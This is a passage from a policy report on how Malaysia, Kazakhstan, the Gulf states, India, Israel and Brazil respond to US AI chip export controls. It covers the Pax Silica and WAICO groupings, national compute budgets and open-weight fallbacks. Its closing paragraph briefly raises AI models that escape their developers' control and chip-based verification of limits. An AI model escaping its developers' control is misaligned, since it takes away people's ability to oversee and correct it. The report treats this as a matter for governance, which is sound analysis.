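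Ten days later MITI introduced its own permit requirement, effective immediately, for anyone moving high-performance AI chips of US origin out of the country or through it (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The ministry wanted to close a gap in its rules while it considered adding the chips to its list of controlled goods. Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade measures, lists the requirement as in force with no end date.

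The legal basis is narrower than the announcement. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on the controlled list. It requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. A smuggler would deny any such suspicion, so the rule works only if officials inspect shipments and question buyers.

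The permit also did not cover renting. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on rented Nvidia servers. No chip left the country, and American law did not then forbid the arrangement. Malaysia had a financial reason not to restrict this business, because Chinese companies were major investors and customers.

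The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases of Nvidia chips had attracted attention before the November 2026 rule. On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist, listing three of them under Malaysia (MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International). Mustaffa reports that American officials saw a "significant risk" of their involvement in diverting advanced hardware. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

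### The response to the November 2026 rule

The Malaysian market reacted before Washington published the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres. The government had begun to doubt the value of some projects even earlier. *Malaysia to adjust foreign investment criteria for data centres amid industry reset* (Tanner) describes the government's review of its incentives after officials found little benefit in rewarding investors simply for spending large sums.

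Two days after the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with it. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the limits on serving third parties, and said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of chips. After the Megaspeed listing, his ministry had the investment authority tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven blacklisted entities.

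Anwar took a firmer position in parliament on 1 December, though he was talking mainly about chip manufacturing, not data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. It would not accept terms that stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. This leaves open whether Malaysia will challenge the limits on Chinese customers of its data centres. Anwar said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

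Investors already treat projects differently depending on their customers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that money had not left the market but that projects that relied heavily on Chinese clients could struggle to raise funds. The former project manager thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". American-owned operators are in a better position because they are exempt from the licence requirement. Data centres that mostly serve shopping sites and social media are also less exposed.

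### Whether policing earned better access

The best argument that Malaysia's permit held Washington back is the timing. Washington did not issue the rule it had drafted in July 2025, and companies in Malaysia could import advanced chips without a licence for another sixteen months. In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls. But the draft rule also covered Thailand, which kept its access for just as long, so something other than the Malaysian permit was probably the reason.

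When the restrictions came, Malaysia got no better terms than Brazil. Singapore was on the same list, although it had prosecuted suspected smugglers. The UAE won an exemption after offering investment, American-run data centres and help in a war. Malaysia had offered mainly to enforce the law, and its permit requirement was aimed at smuggling rather than the rented computing power that Washington wanted to restrict.

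Enforcement may still protect Malaysia from worse treatment, since countries that tolerate evasion risk further penalties under the November rule. It could also help Malaysian companies when they apply for licences. The Aolani project will be an early test if its chips are in use, because existing arrangements to serve Chinese companies above a new threshold need an American licence by mid-February 2027. At 82,000 H100-equivalents, the project is more than a hundred times over that threshold.

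## Joining the American and Chinese AI groupings

The countries described so far have mostly dealt with the United States and China bilaterally. They can now also join a grouping led by either. The United States launched Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Joining one has so far required little of governments and brought them little they could not get otherwise.

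### What Pax Silica members promise and receive

Pax Silica is based on a short declaration, which Japan's government published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration covers subjects from minerals and energy to semiconductors and frontier models. The signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", resist dumping and overcapacity, and build trusted data centres and cables. They also consider it important to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". These concerns match common American complaints about China, which the text never names.

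The declaration comes closest to offering a benefit where it says signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which commits them only to try. It gives no quantities or dates and does not mention export licences. It sets up no secretariat or budget, and it does not stop signatories from joining another grouping.

Membership in Pax Silica does not change any licence requirement. Singapore was a founding member and signed a second Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026, one day before Washington released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going there. Qatar joined at about the same time as the UAE, but only the UAE won an exemption in July, after helping in the war with Iran. The June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for members either, although the declaration lists frontier models among the technologies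 members should work on together.

Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, but public money is scarcer. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The full amount would come to only about $10 million per signatory. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

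The U.S. Department of State has also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would check cargo records for suspicious shipments and speed up trusted ones. It would start in Panama, but the department told applicants in its *Questions and Answers* (2026) to plan for other Pax Silica signatories too. The system might catch smuggled chips, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre in Johor, which was Washington's main concern by November.

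The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian newspapers presented the grouping as a semiconductor initiative. The State Department, however, had always said it was mainly about AI. Carnegie also reports that some commentators saw the grouping as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders. Such a club would give India some protection if members agreed not to use chokepoints against each other, but the declaration contains no such promise.

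### Who has joined Pax Silica

The seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, which the Hudson Institute called a milestone in the administration's economic diplomacy. India joined in February.

The largest group to sign the Pax Silica declaration did so at a summit in Washington on 25 June. Kazakhstan was among them. The European Commission signed for the European Union, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France had at first opposed the EU's signing, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

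Sources disagree slightly about the total number of signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, counted 25 in August, while Brookings counted 24 in September. The difference may come from the June summit, for which Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. The total may have risen since. Lithuania's government has published the text on its website as the *Pax Silica Declaration* but does not say whether Lithuania has signed.

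At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. It also covers wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure. Signing is a symbolic commitment, and the signatories include countries outside Pax Silica.

A smaller group has since gone further. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November has ten signatories, whom Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists as the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India. They agreed to treat the protection of technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and proposed five working groups:

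- innovation policy;
- adoption of advanced AI;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- secure industrial hubs;
- technology security and resilience.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the new declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The working group on technology security is the most likely source of future restrictions, because it could lead members to adopt similar export controls. China's official Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the ten countries an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain.

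### What WAICO offers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because it has a treaty and a permanent seat in Shanghai.

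China has said much less about how the organisation will work. The state news agency's account, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists the organisation's principles, such as "extensive consultation", but no governing bodies, voting rules, fees or specific duties for members. Many signatories would benefit from training for engineers, centres that help businesses and ministries apply AI, and computing infrastructure, but the account includes no commitment to provide a fixed amount of any of these.

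Safety appears there only in the general aim of ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The account mentions no requirement for members to test their models, report accidents or hold back a dangerous release. Pax Silica's declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential to the members' security and prosperity but sets no standard for those systems either.

China's clearest offer is its open-weight models. President Xi Jinping promoted them when he launched WAICO, and The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts them with the investment and shared controls that Pax Silica offers. But countries can use these models without joining WAICO, as Sarvam does in India. Membership could become more valuable if China limited foreign access to its best models, as Reuters reported it was considering, and exempted members, though China has not said it would do so.

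China's political offer may matter more to some governments. In July, China took a paper on "digital sovereignty" to the United Nations, arguing that every country may choose its own path in developing technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Xi argued at the Shanghai summit that no single country should monopolise AI. His argument was easy to understand because the United States had cut all foreigners off from two leading models five weeks earlier.

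The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries in all. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 19 August, WAICO had 38 signatories. Governments usually have to ratify a treaty of this kind after signing it, so some of the 38 may not be bound by it yet.

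| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Joined January 2026 | Signed | Not a member |
| Saudi Arabia | Not confirmed | Did not sign | Not confirmed |
| Qatar | Joined January 2026 | Signed | Not a member |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Signed | Not a member |
| Israel | Founder, December 2025 | Signed | Not a member |
| Brazil | Not a member | Did not sign | Founder, July 2026 |
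| Malaysia | Not confirmed | Did not sign | Not confirmed |
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Did not sign | Founder, July 2026 |

The label "Not a member" is based on reports, the latest from 9 November, that Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groupings. If those reports are right, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia can each belong to at most one.

### Kazakhstan's double membership

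Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later. The country borders China and Russia and has long tried to keep good relations with every major power, an approach it calls a multi-vector foreign policy. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) describes the two memberships as part of that policy.

Kazakhstan's main value to Washington is its raw materials. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28 per cent of deliveries to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada's. American technology companies want more nuclear power for their data centres, so this supply is relevant to AI even though Kazakhstan makes no advanced chips. Its Ulba plant also produces nuclear-fuel pellets and processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium. China has restricted exports of gallium, a metal used in some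 chips, and a mining group plans to produce 15 tonnes of it a year in Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan has also divided its AI projects between the American and Chinese sides. It developed its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and bought OpenAI licences for teachers across the country. In June 2026 it signed AI agreements worth $10 billion with American companies, according to The Times of Central Asia's *U.S.-Kazakhstan Relations*, which does not say how much is committed spending.

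Allen Alekeyev, in the opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), argues that Kazakhstan's government offers each side something different. It offers Washington a place to promote American rules, including the "Washington Model", a voluntary code on safe AI development that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. It also offers Beijing support for a new institution, WAICO, whose first meeting President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has proposed holding in Astana. Kazakhstan has practical reasons to deal with the American companies too, since its AI law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content, and those companies own most of the widely used systems.

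Alekeyev accepts that the core technology will stay abroad but thinks the rules are still open enough for Kazakhstan to influence them. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting in Kazakhstan on AI and security. This shows that Kazakhstan can convene other governments, but Alekeyev gives no example of it changing what the United States or China does.

So far, the terms of the two memberships do not conflict. Pax Silica's declaration has no exclusivity clause, and China has published no WAICO duty that would violate the declaration. A particular project could more easily cause a conflict. If Kazakhstan put American chips in a data centre that a Chinese company ran, Washington would object whether or not WAICO existed, and it could refuse the export licence.

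### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. It describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The State Department would not comment on the leak. China's embassy said that politicising technology would hold back AI everywhere.

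According to Alekeyev, the only source on this point, the department had not sent the letter by 9 November. No other account contradicts him. Kazakhstan has not commented publicly on the letter and continues to work with both sides. In September, Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (Pax Silica or WAICO) said that the country was reportedly being asked to choose between them. That month the American consul general told The Astana Times (2026) that relations with Kazakhstan had "never been stronger", in the words of the interview's headline.

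Kazakhstan was absent from the San Francisco Declaration, but so were the European Union and more than a dozen other Pax Silica signatories, none of which is known to have joined WAICO. Kazakhstan's absence therefore does not establish that it was penalized. WAICO grew to 38 members, but at least five of the nine newcomers signed two weeks before the leak, so the growth does not show that countries were defying Washington.

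The draft would also add a condition to a text that governments have already signed. Lithuania's copy of the declaration keeps the original wording, with no clause on other memberships. Washington could still enforce the condition informally by leaving a country out of meetings, investments and working groups.

Brookings notes that the draft never names China, and that the word "duplicative" could cover cooperation unrelated to Beijing. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool some of their computing power and models while still working within Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's. Under the draft's wording, American officials could object to that pooling as well. Giving it up would be a greater loss for Japan or Germany than giving up WAICO, which neither had shown any sign of wanting to join.

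### Whether states will have to choose

The main reason to think middle powers will have to choose between the two groupings is American control of chips. Washington does not need an exclusivity clause, since it can delay a licence or change a country's status within weeks. It has forced such a choice before, when G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and Chinese investments. None of the ten governments in the November declaration is known to belong to WAICO. If their working groups agree on common export controls, a country that belongs to both groupings may be shut out.

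In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026), Shkurti Özdemir expects states to avoid choosing between the two groupings, because each recruits from a different level of the same supply chain. The membership partly supports this. Japan and South Korea make chip materials and memory, while most WAICO members mainly buy or use AI technology. But politics explains some of the pattern better, since Washington would not invite Russia or Iran despite Russia's large mineral reserves and Iran's plentiful energy.

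Events since August suggest that most governments can avoid a formal choice. Washington had still not sent the letter almost three months after the leak, and punishing Kazakhstan would put at risk more than a quarter of the uranium supply for American reactors. More than a hundred UN members had signed neither founding text by late August, even counting the EU's signature for all its member states. Many of these non-signatories have no large chip order for Washington to delay.

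The new licence list does not match membership of the groupings either. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, and Singapore helped found Pax Silica, yet all three are on the list. A Brazilian company that wants Nvidia chips therefore has no evidence that it would get a licence if Brazil left WAICO. It would have to satisfy American officials about who will own and use the chips.

Malaysia would find it hard to copy Kazakhstan's position, which depends on uranium that American reactors need. Malaysia's data centres need American chips and depend partly on Chinese customers. Even if Malaysia joined neither grouping, it would have to decide which of those customers to keep.

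## What the national responses have achieved

A government that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it or control over it in several ways. The supplier's government can deny it chips or order a developer to withdraw a hosted model. Suppliers can raise prices or ration computing power when it runs short. Foreign authorities can use their power over a supplier to obtain the dependent government's data. The Gulf states, India, Israel, Brazil and Malaysia have concentrated on getting chips, although they could lose access to a hosted model much faster than access to chips.

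| Response | Refusal of chips | Loss of a hosted model | Higher prices or rationing | Foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with money (Gulf) | Good protection while the deal lasts | None | Some, from capacity built locally | More exposed, because American companies run most sites |
| Public computing (India, Israel) | Installed chips keep working | Only with a model the state can run itself | Good for subsidised users | Some, if the operator is local |
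| Making chips (India) | None for several years | None | None yet | Little, because the factories abroad use American equipment |
| Chinese suppliers (Brazil, Malaysia) | Little, because Chinese chips are scarce | Good, with downloaded weights | Good for models | Chinese instead of American law for cloud services |
| Favour as an ally (Israel) | Goodwill but no guarantee | None in June 2026 | None | None |

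### What each response has gained

Bargaining has produced the clearest improvement, since the UAE's government and G42 can now import chips without a licence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the UAE as its example of alignment from a position of strength, but also warns that alignment is a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless the company becomes American.

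American-owned data centres can obtain chips more easily, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data, even when they store it abroad. According to Chatham House, concern about the law is growing even among allies. A Brazilian ministry that rents from an American-owned data centre avoids the new licence requirement, but American authorities could demand its data.

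The Gulf's cheap energy may matter less than how fast it can build. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment, the time needed to get a data centre running affects returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Israel's four-month freeze on grid connections therefore looks expensive, and Brazil's tax relief seems to have targeted a secondary problem.

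Public computing gives a government time if it is refused access to advanced AI. Israel has achieved this on a small scale and India on a larger one, while Brazil is still waiting for its supercomputer. Subsidised chips also protect universities and start-ups from a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

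India's chip programme may eventually reduce the country's import bill, but it does not yet protect India from restrictions on access. Chinese suppliers have provided middle powers with usable models but very few chips, though an offer from Huawei can prompt a better American offer, as it did in Egypt.

Seeking favour as an ally has the weakest record. Israel's agreements with Washington include no promise of chips or models, and Singapore helped found Pax Silica but still ended up on the November licence list. Allies may receive help that never becomes public, so Israel could have gained more than the public record shows.

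### The cost of keeping up

None of these countries can train frontier models at the pace of the leading developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a budget that covers the full cost of a leading model today would cover between a twelfth and a quarter of the cost in two years. The paper also estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

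Cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of developing advanced AI. In a 2024 study of training costs, Ben Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of development costs, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent and research staff for most of the rest.

Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings. Much of that is for AI. The total is about $1.9 billion a day, so India's five-year AI budget of $1.08 billion would cover about 14 hours of the companies' spending. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because the companies also need data centres to serve billions of customers.

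A fairer test is how many chips a national budget would buy if the government spent all of it on them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and their data centres would cost $275 billion to $300 billion, or $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. Israel's Modi'in site cost about $380 million for 4,000 such chips, or $95,000 each. These figures are close enough to use $95,000 as the price of one installed chip.

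At that price, India's budget would buy about 11,400 chips. A one-gigawatt cluster, the size American developers are now building, holds about 330,000 and would cost some $31 billion. One way to compare the two is by how long each would take to train the same model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. A Blackwell B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed it performs 9 × 10¹⁴ a second.

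| Budget | Amount | Chips at $95,000 | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malaysia's national AI project | $494 million | 5,200 | 3.4 years |
| Brazil's plan, computing infrastructure only | about $520 million | 5,500 | 3.2 years |
| Israel's AI directorate, 2026 | about $900 million | 9,500 | 1.9 years |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | $1.08 billion | 11,400 | 1.5 years |
| One-gigawatt frontier cluster | about $31 billion | 330,000 | 20 days |

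These times make the national programmes look stronger than they are, because their budgets must also pay for staff, electricity and other projects. The IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises the use of chips that companies own. A developer also needs computing power outside the main training run, including for the AI agents that now write much of its code. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single xAI cluster, which is more than the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

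The cost of chips does not prevent a middle power from training a respectable model like Kimi K2, as the Indian and Israeli examples above showed. But a frontier project costs far more than any of these budgets could cover.

Richer groups of states face the same problem. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". Brookings puts the public funding at up to 10 billion euros and the private investment hoped for at 20 billion or more. The total of 30 billion euros (about $35 billion) would pay for roughly one of the gigawatt clusters in the table, but it would be split among as many as seven sites.

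### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that cannot train a frontier model can keep a copy of someone else's open-weight model for emergencies. How useful this is depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed on this index by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate of about three months, from October 2025.

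Later measurements suggest that the gap has narrowed again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on the same index on 1 September. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap by how many days earlier closed models reached the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so a government that chose Ergo to avoid a Chinese model would be almost twice as far behind.

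A three-month delay matters little for much ordinary work. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic a large business. Mozilla has long promoted open software, but the independent measurements support its general conclusion.

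Open-weight models are a weaker fallback in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June suspension. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

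A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July shows what such a lag can mean. The models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Vetted defenders with access to a model like Mythos 5 would have lost most of this capability if they had fallen back on Kimi K3.

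Running such a model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If an operator stores each in 4 bits, a common form of compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the model and some working data. At $95,000 a chip, including a share of the building, that server costs about $760,000.

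Serving a whole government would take more chips. If 100,000 officials each used 200,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, together they would need about 700,000 tokens a second. At 1,920 tokens a second per chip, the slower result in the Nvidia test described earlier, that would require about 360 chips, costing $34 million. A model as large as Kimi K3 might need several times as many. If officials used AI agents that consumed ten times the tokens, even the 360-chip estimate would rise to 3,600, more than three times the number in Israel's national supercomputer.

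The government also needs engineers to maintain the system, test each new release and connect it to the software that officials use. If it leaves this work until an emergency, it will not be able to replace Claude or ChatGPT quickly with a downloaded model. India's Token Factory already does much of this work for its customers.

Access to future models is less certain than access to those already downloaded. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, and China has considered limits of its own.

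### Leverage from chokepoints

Some middle powers have chip suppliers that the leaders cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC and the South Korean memory makers are almost as hard to replace. None of the countries this report compares is in a similar position. The Gulf has energy and capital, India has customers and engineers, and Israel has chip design teams that belong to Nvidia.

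Leverage from a supply chokepoint may work only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls it a potentially depreciating asset, because providers will look for other suppliers after a country threatens them. A country also may not fully control its chokepoint, since American law covers some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Countries can also lose a strong position when a company is sold. Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, a major strategic loss.

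The record since 2025 gives only limited support to the idea that controlling a chokepoint in the chip supply chain helps a country keep access to advanced AI. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all in Tier 1 of the AI Diffusion Rule, but so were Ireland and New Zealand, which have no similar leverage. In June 2026 the order on Anthropic's models applied to Dutch and South Korean users as it did to everyone else. No government is known to have threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment or memory chips in response, so the episode does not show what such a threat could achieve.

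### Four possible futures

Whether chips, models or leverage matter most depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues describe four scenarios that combine fast or slow progress at the frontier with a large or small "frontier premium", the advantage of frontier systems over cheap alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few developers pull away because they have more chips and can stop rivals from copying them, and Washington restricts the best systems. The names of the other three scenarios indicate their pace of progress and size of premium. The last column of the table applies all four to the responses in this report.

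| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Response that does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Leverage over the supply chain; failing that, a bargain like the UAE's |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargaining or favour as an ally, to secure a better tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Public computing for open models, with rapid adoption |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap models from several suppliers, including Chinese ones |

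The Carnegie paper rates leverage over the supply chain as valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Domestic chipmaking does not rank first in any of these futures, because India's programme is unlikely to produce a competitive AI processor soon. It could still prove worthwhile over decades. The paper notes that Taiwan would be worse off had it not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

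The present has features of more than one scenario. Progress is fast, but for office work the most advanced models have a small enough advantage that a country with its own servers could manage with an open model. Their advantage is larger in cybersecurity, where Washington has already shown that it will restrict access. A government may therefore need public computing for its ministries and a negotiated arrangement for the agency that defends its networks. The advantage can also grow even if the lag behind the frontier stays the same, because models released three months apart differ more when progress is faster.

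### Buying access or pooling capability

Leicht argues that middle powers should buy frontier AI on better terms instead of building it. Under the "compute for access" deals that Leicht proposes, a government would help a foreign developer build data centres and receive guaranteed use of its models in return. The proposal separates three dangers that need different protection:

- **Rising prices.** Software that can switch between models keeps suppliers competing.
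- **Rationing.** Contracts with data centres in several countries, and some at home, reduce dependence on any one of them.
- **A complete cut-off.** A secure local data centre can run models for national security, while a second-rank developer such as Mistral serves as a fallback that allies share.

The weakness of a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI is that it does not bind the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy in June. Leicht acknowledged the problem within days of the order, writing that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI under the current administration. A local copy of the model weights would give better protection, but developers have strong commercial reasons not to provide one.

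A group of allied democracies could instead build a frontier developer of its own. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, including the 3 million chips. He told Reed in an interview that he expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would depend on Nvidia's chips and, at first, on American programming agents. Leicht therefore proposes that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the sales. He considers this project the only complete protection but thinks it will probably never happen.

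Brookings recommends a smaller form of pooling, in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share large training runs, computing power, testing and data, while each country kept control of its own applications. It recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who operates the AI and under which law. Governments would commit to buying from each other's suppliers, which would give those companies the revenue to grow.

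Chatham House also thinks pooling makes members harder to isolate, and that it works best when states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. These conditions are hard to meet. Washington could offer one member better access in return for leaving, and Stanford FSI expects that it will have reason to make such an offer. Money is another obstacle, since Brookings estimates that its plan needs several hundred billion dollars while existing programmes can provide tens of billions. Brookings's most promising example, Japan's Noetra project, will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export controls could still affect it.

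Leicht rejects modest alternatives to a frontier project, arguing that a developer a few months behind will not help if Washington withholds models that everyone needs, and that importing is cheaper if it does not. This argument leaves out temporary losses of access, such as the eighteen-day one in June. A model three months behind would have been useful then, and would be useful in a longer interruption. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj makes the related objection that Leicht's essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

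Despite their labels, both sides expect middle powers to keep buying American technology and want some independent capacity in reserve. IPPR's *Locked in* (November 2026) combines the two positions for Britain, which it describes as unlikely to control a chokepoint alone. It recommends managing dependence on American models by working with other middle powers that can contribute real capability.

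For the countries compared here, buying from several suppliers and keeping an open model ready is the stronger plan at present. It costs tens of millions of dollars to start and does not depend on a coalition that doesn't exist yet. Pooling makes more sense for Europe, Japan and South Korea, which have industries to contribute and could negotiate for access together. Neither plan helps much if officials and companies don't use the AI they obtain. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to governments and economies is where middle powers can compete and even lead.

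### How much the restrictions caused

Many of these programmes, including the UAE's Falcon models, the IndiaAI Mission, Brazil's plan and Malaysia's data-centre boom, began before the United States introduced the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers in January 2025. Israel had also been writing national AI plans for years. The rule cannot have caused any of these, although the October 2022 controls on China had already shown that the United States could restrict exports of advanced chips.

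Governments had reasons to act besides restricted access. Stanford FSI finds that they want AI suited to local languages and conditions, and that they fear foreign companies will extract their data and wealth. Those motives explain India's speech models and Brazil's advice service for farmers better than export controls do. The June suspension strengthened the existing case for independence, but there was little time for new programmes to result from it. Israel's cabinet approved its large AI programme four days after the suspension was ordered, too soon for the order to have been the main cause.

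The restrictions had a clearer effect on the terms countries accepted. They explain G42's break with Huawei, the UAE's matching investment in the United States and probably the timing of Malaysia's permit requirement. Without the restrictions, the Gulf states would probably still have built large data centres, but they would have had less reason to let American companies run most of them.

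## How alternative chips and models affect control of dangerous AI

The responses compared above also affect how well governments could enforce limits on dangerous AI, such as models that help terrorists develop weapons or that escape their developers' control. If states agreed on limits, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Many proposals rely on chips for that evidence, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in large buildings with heavy power connections, whereas the trained model is a file that anyone can copy unseen.

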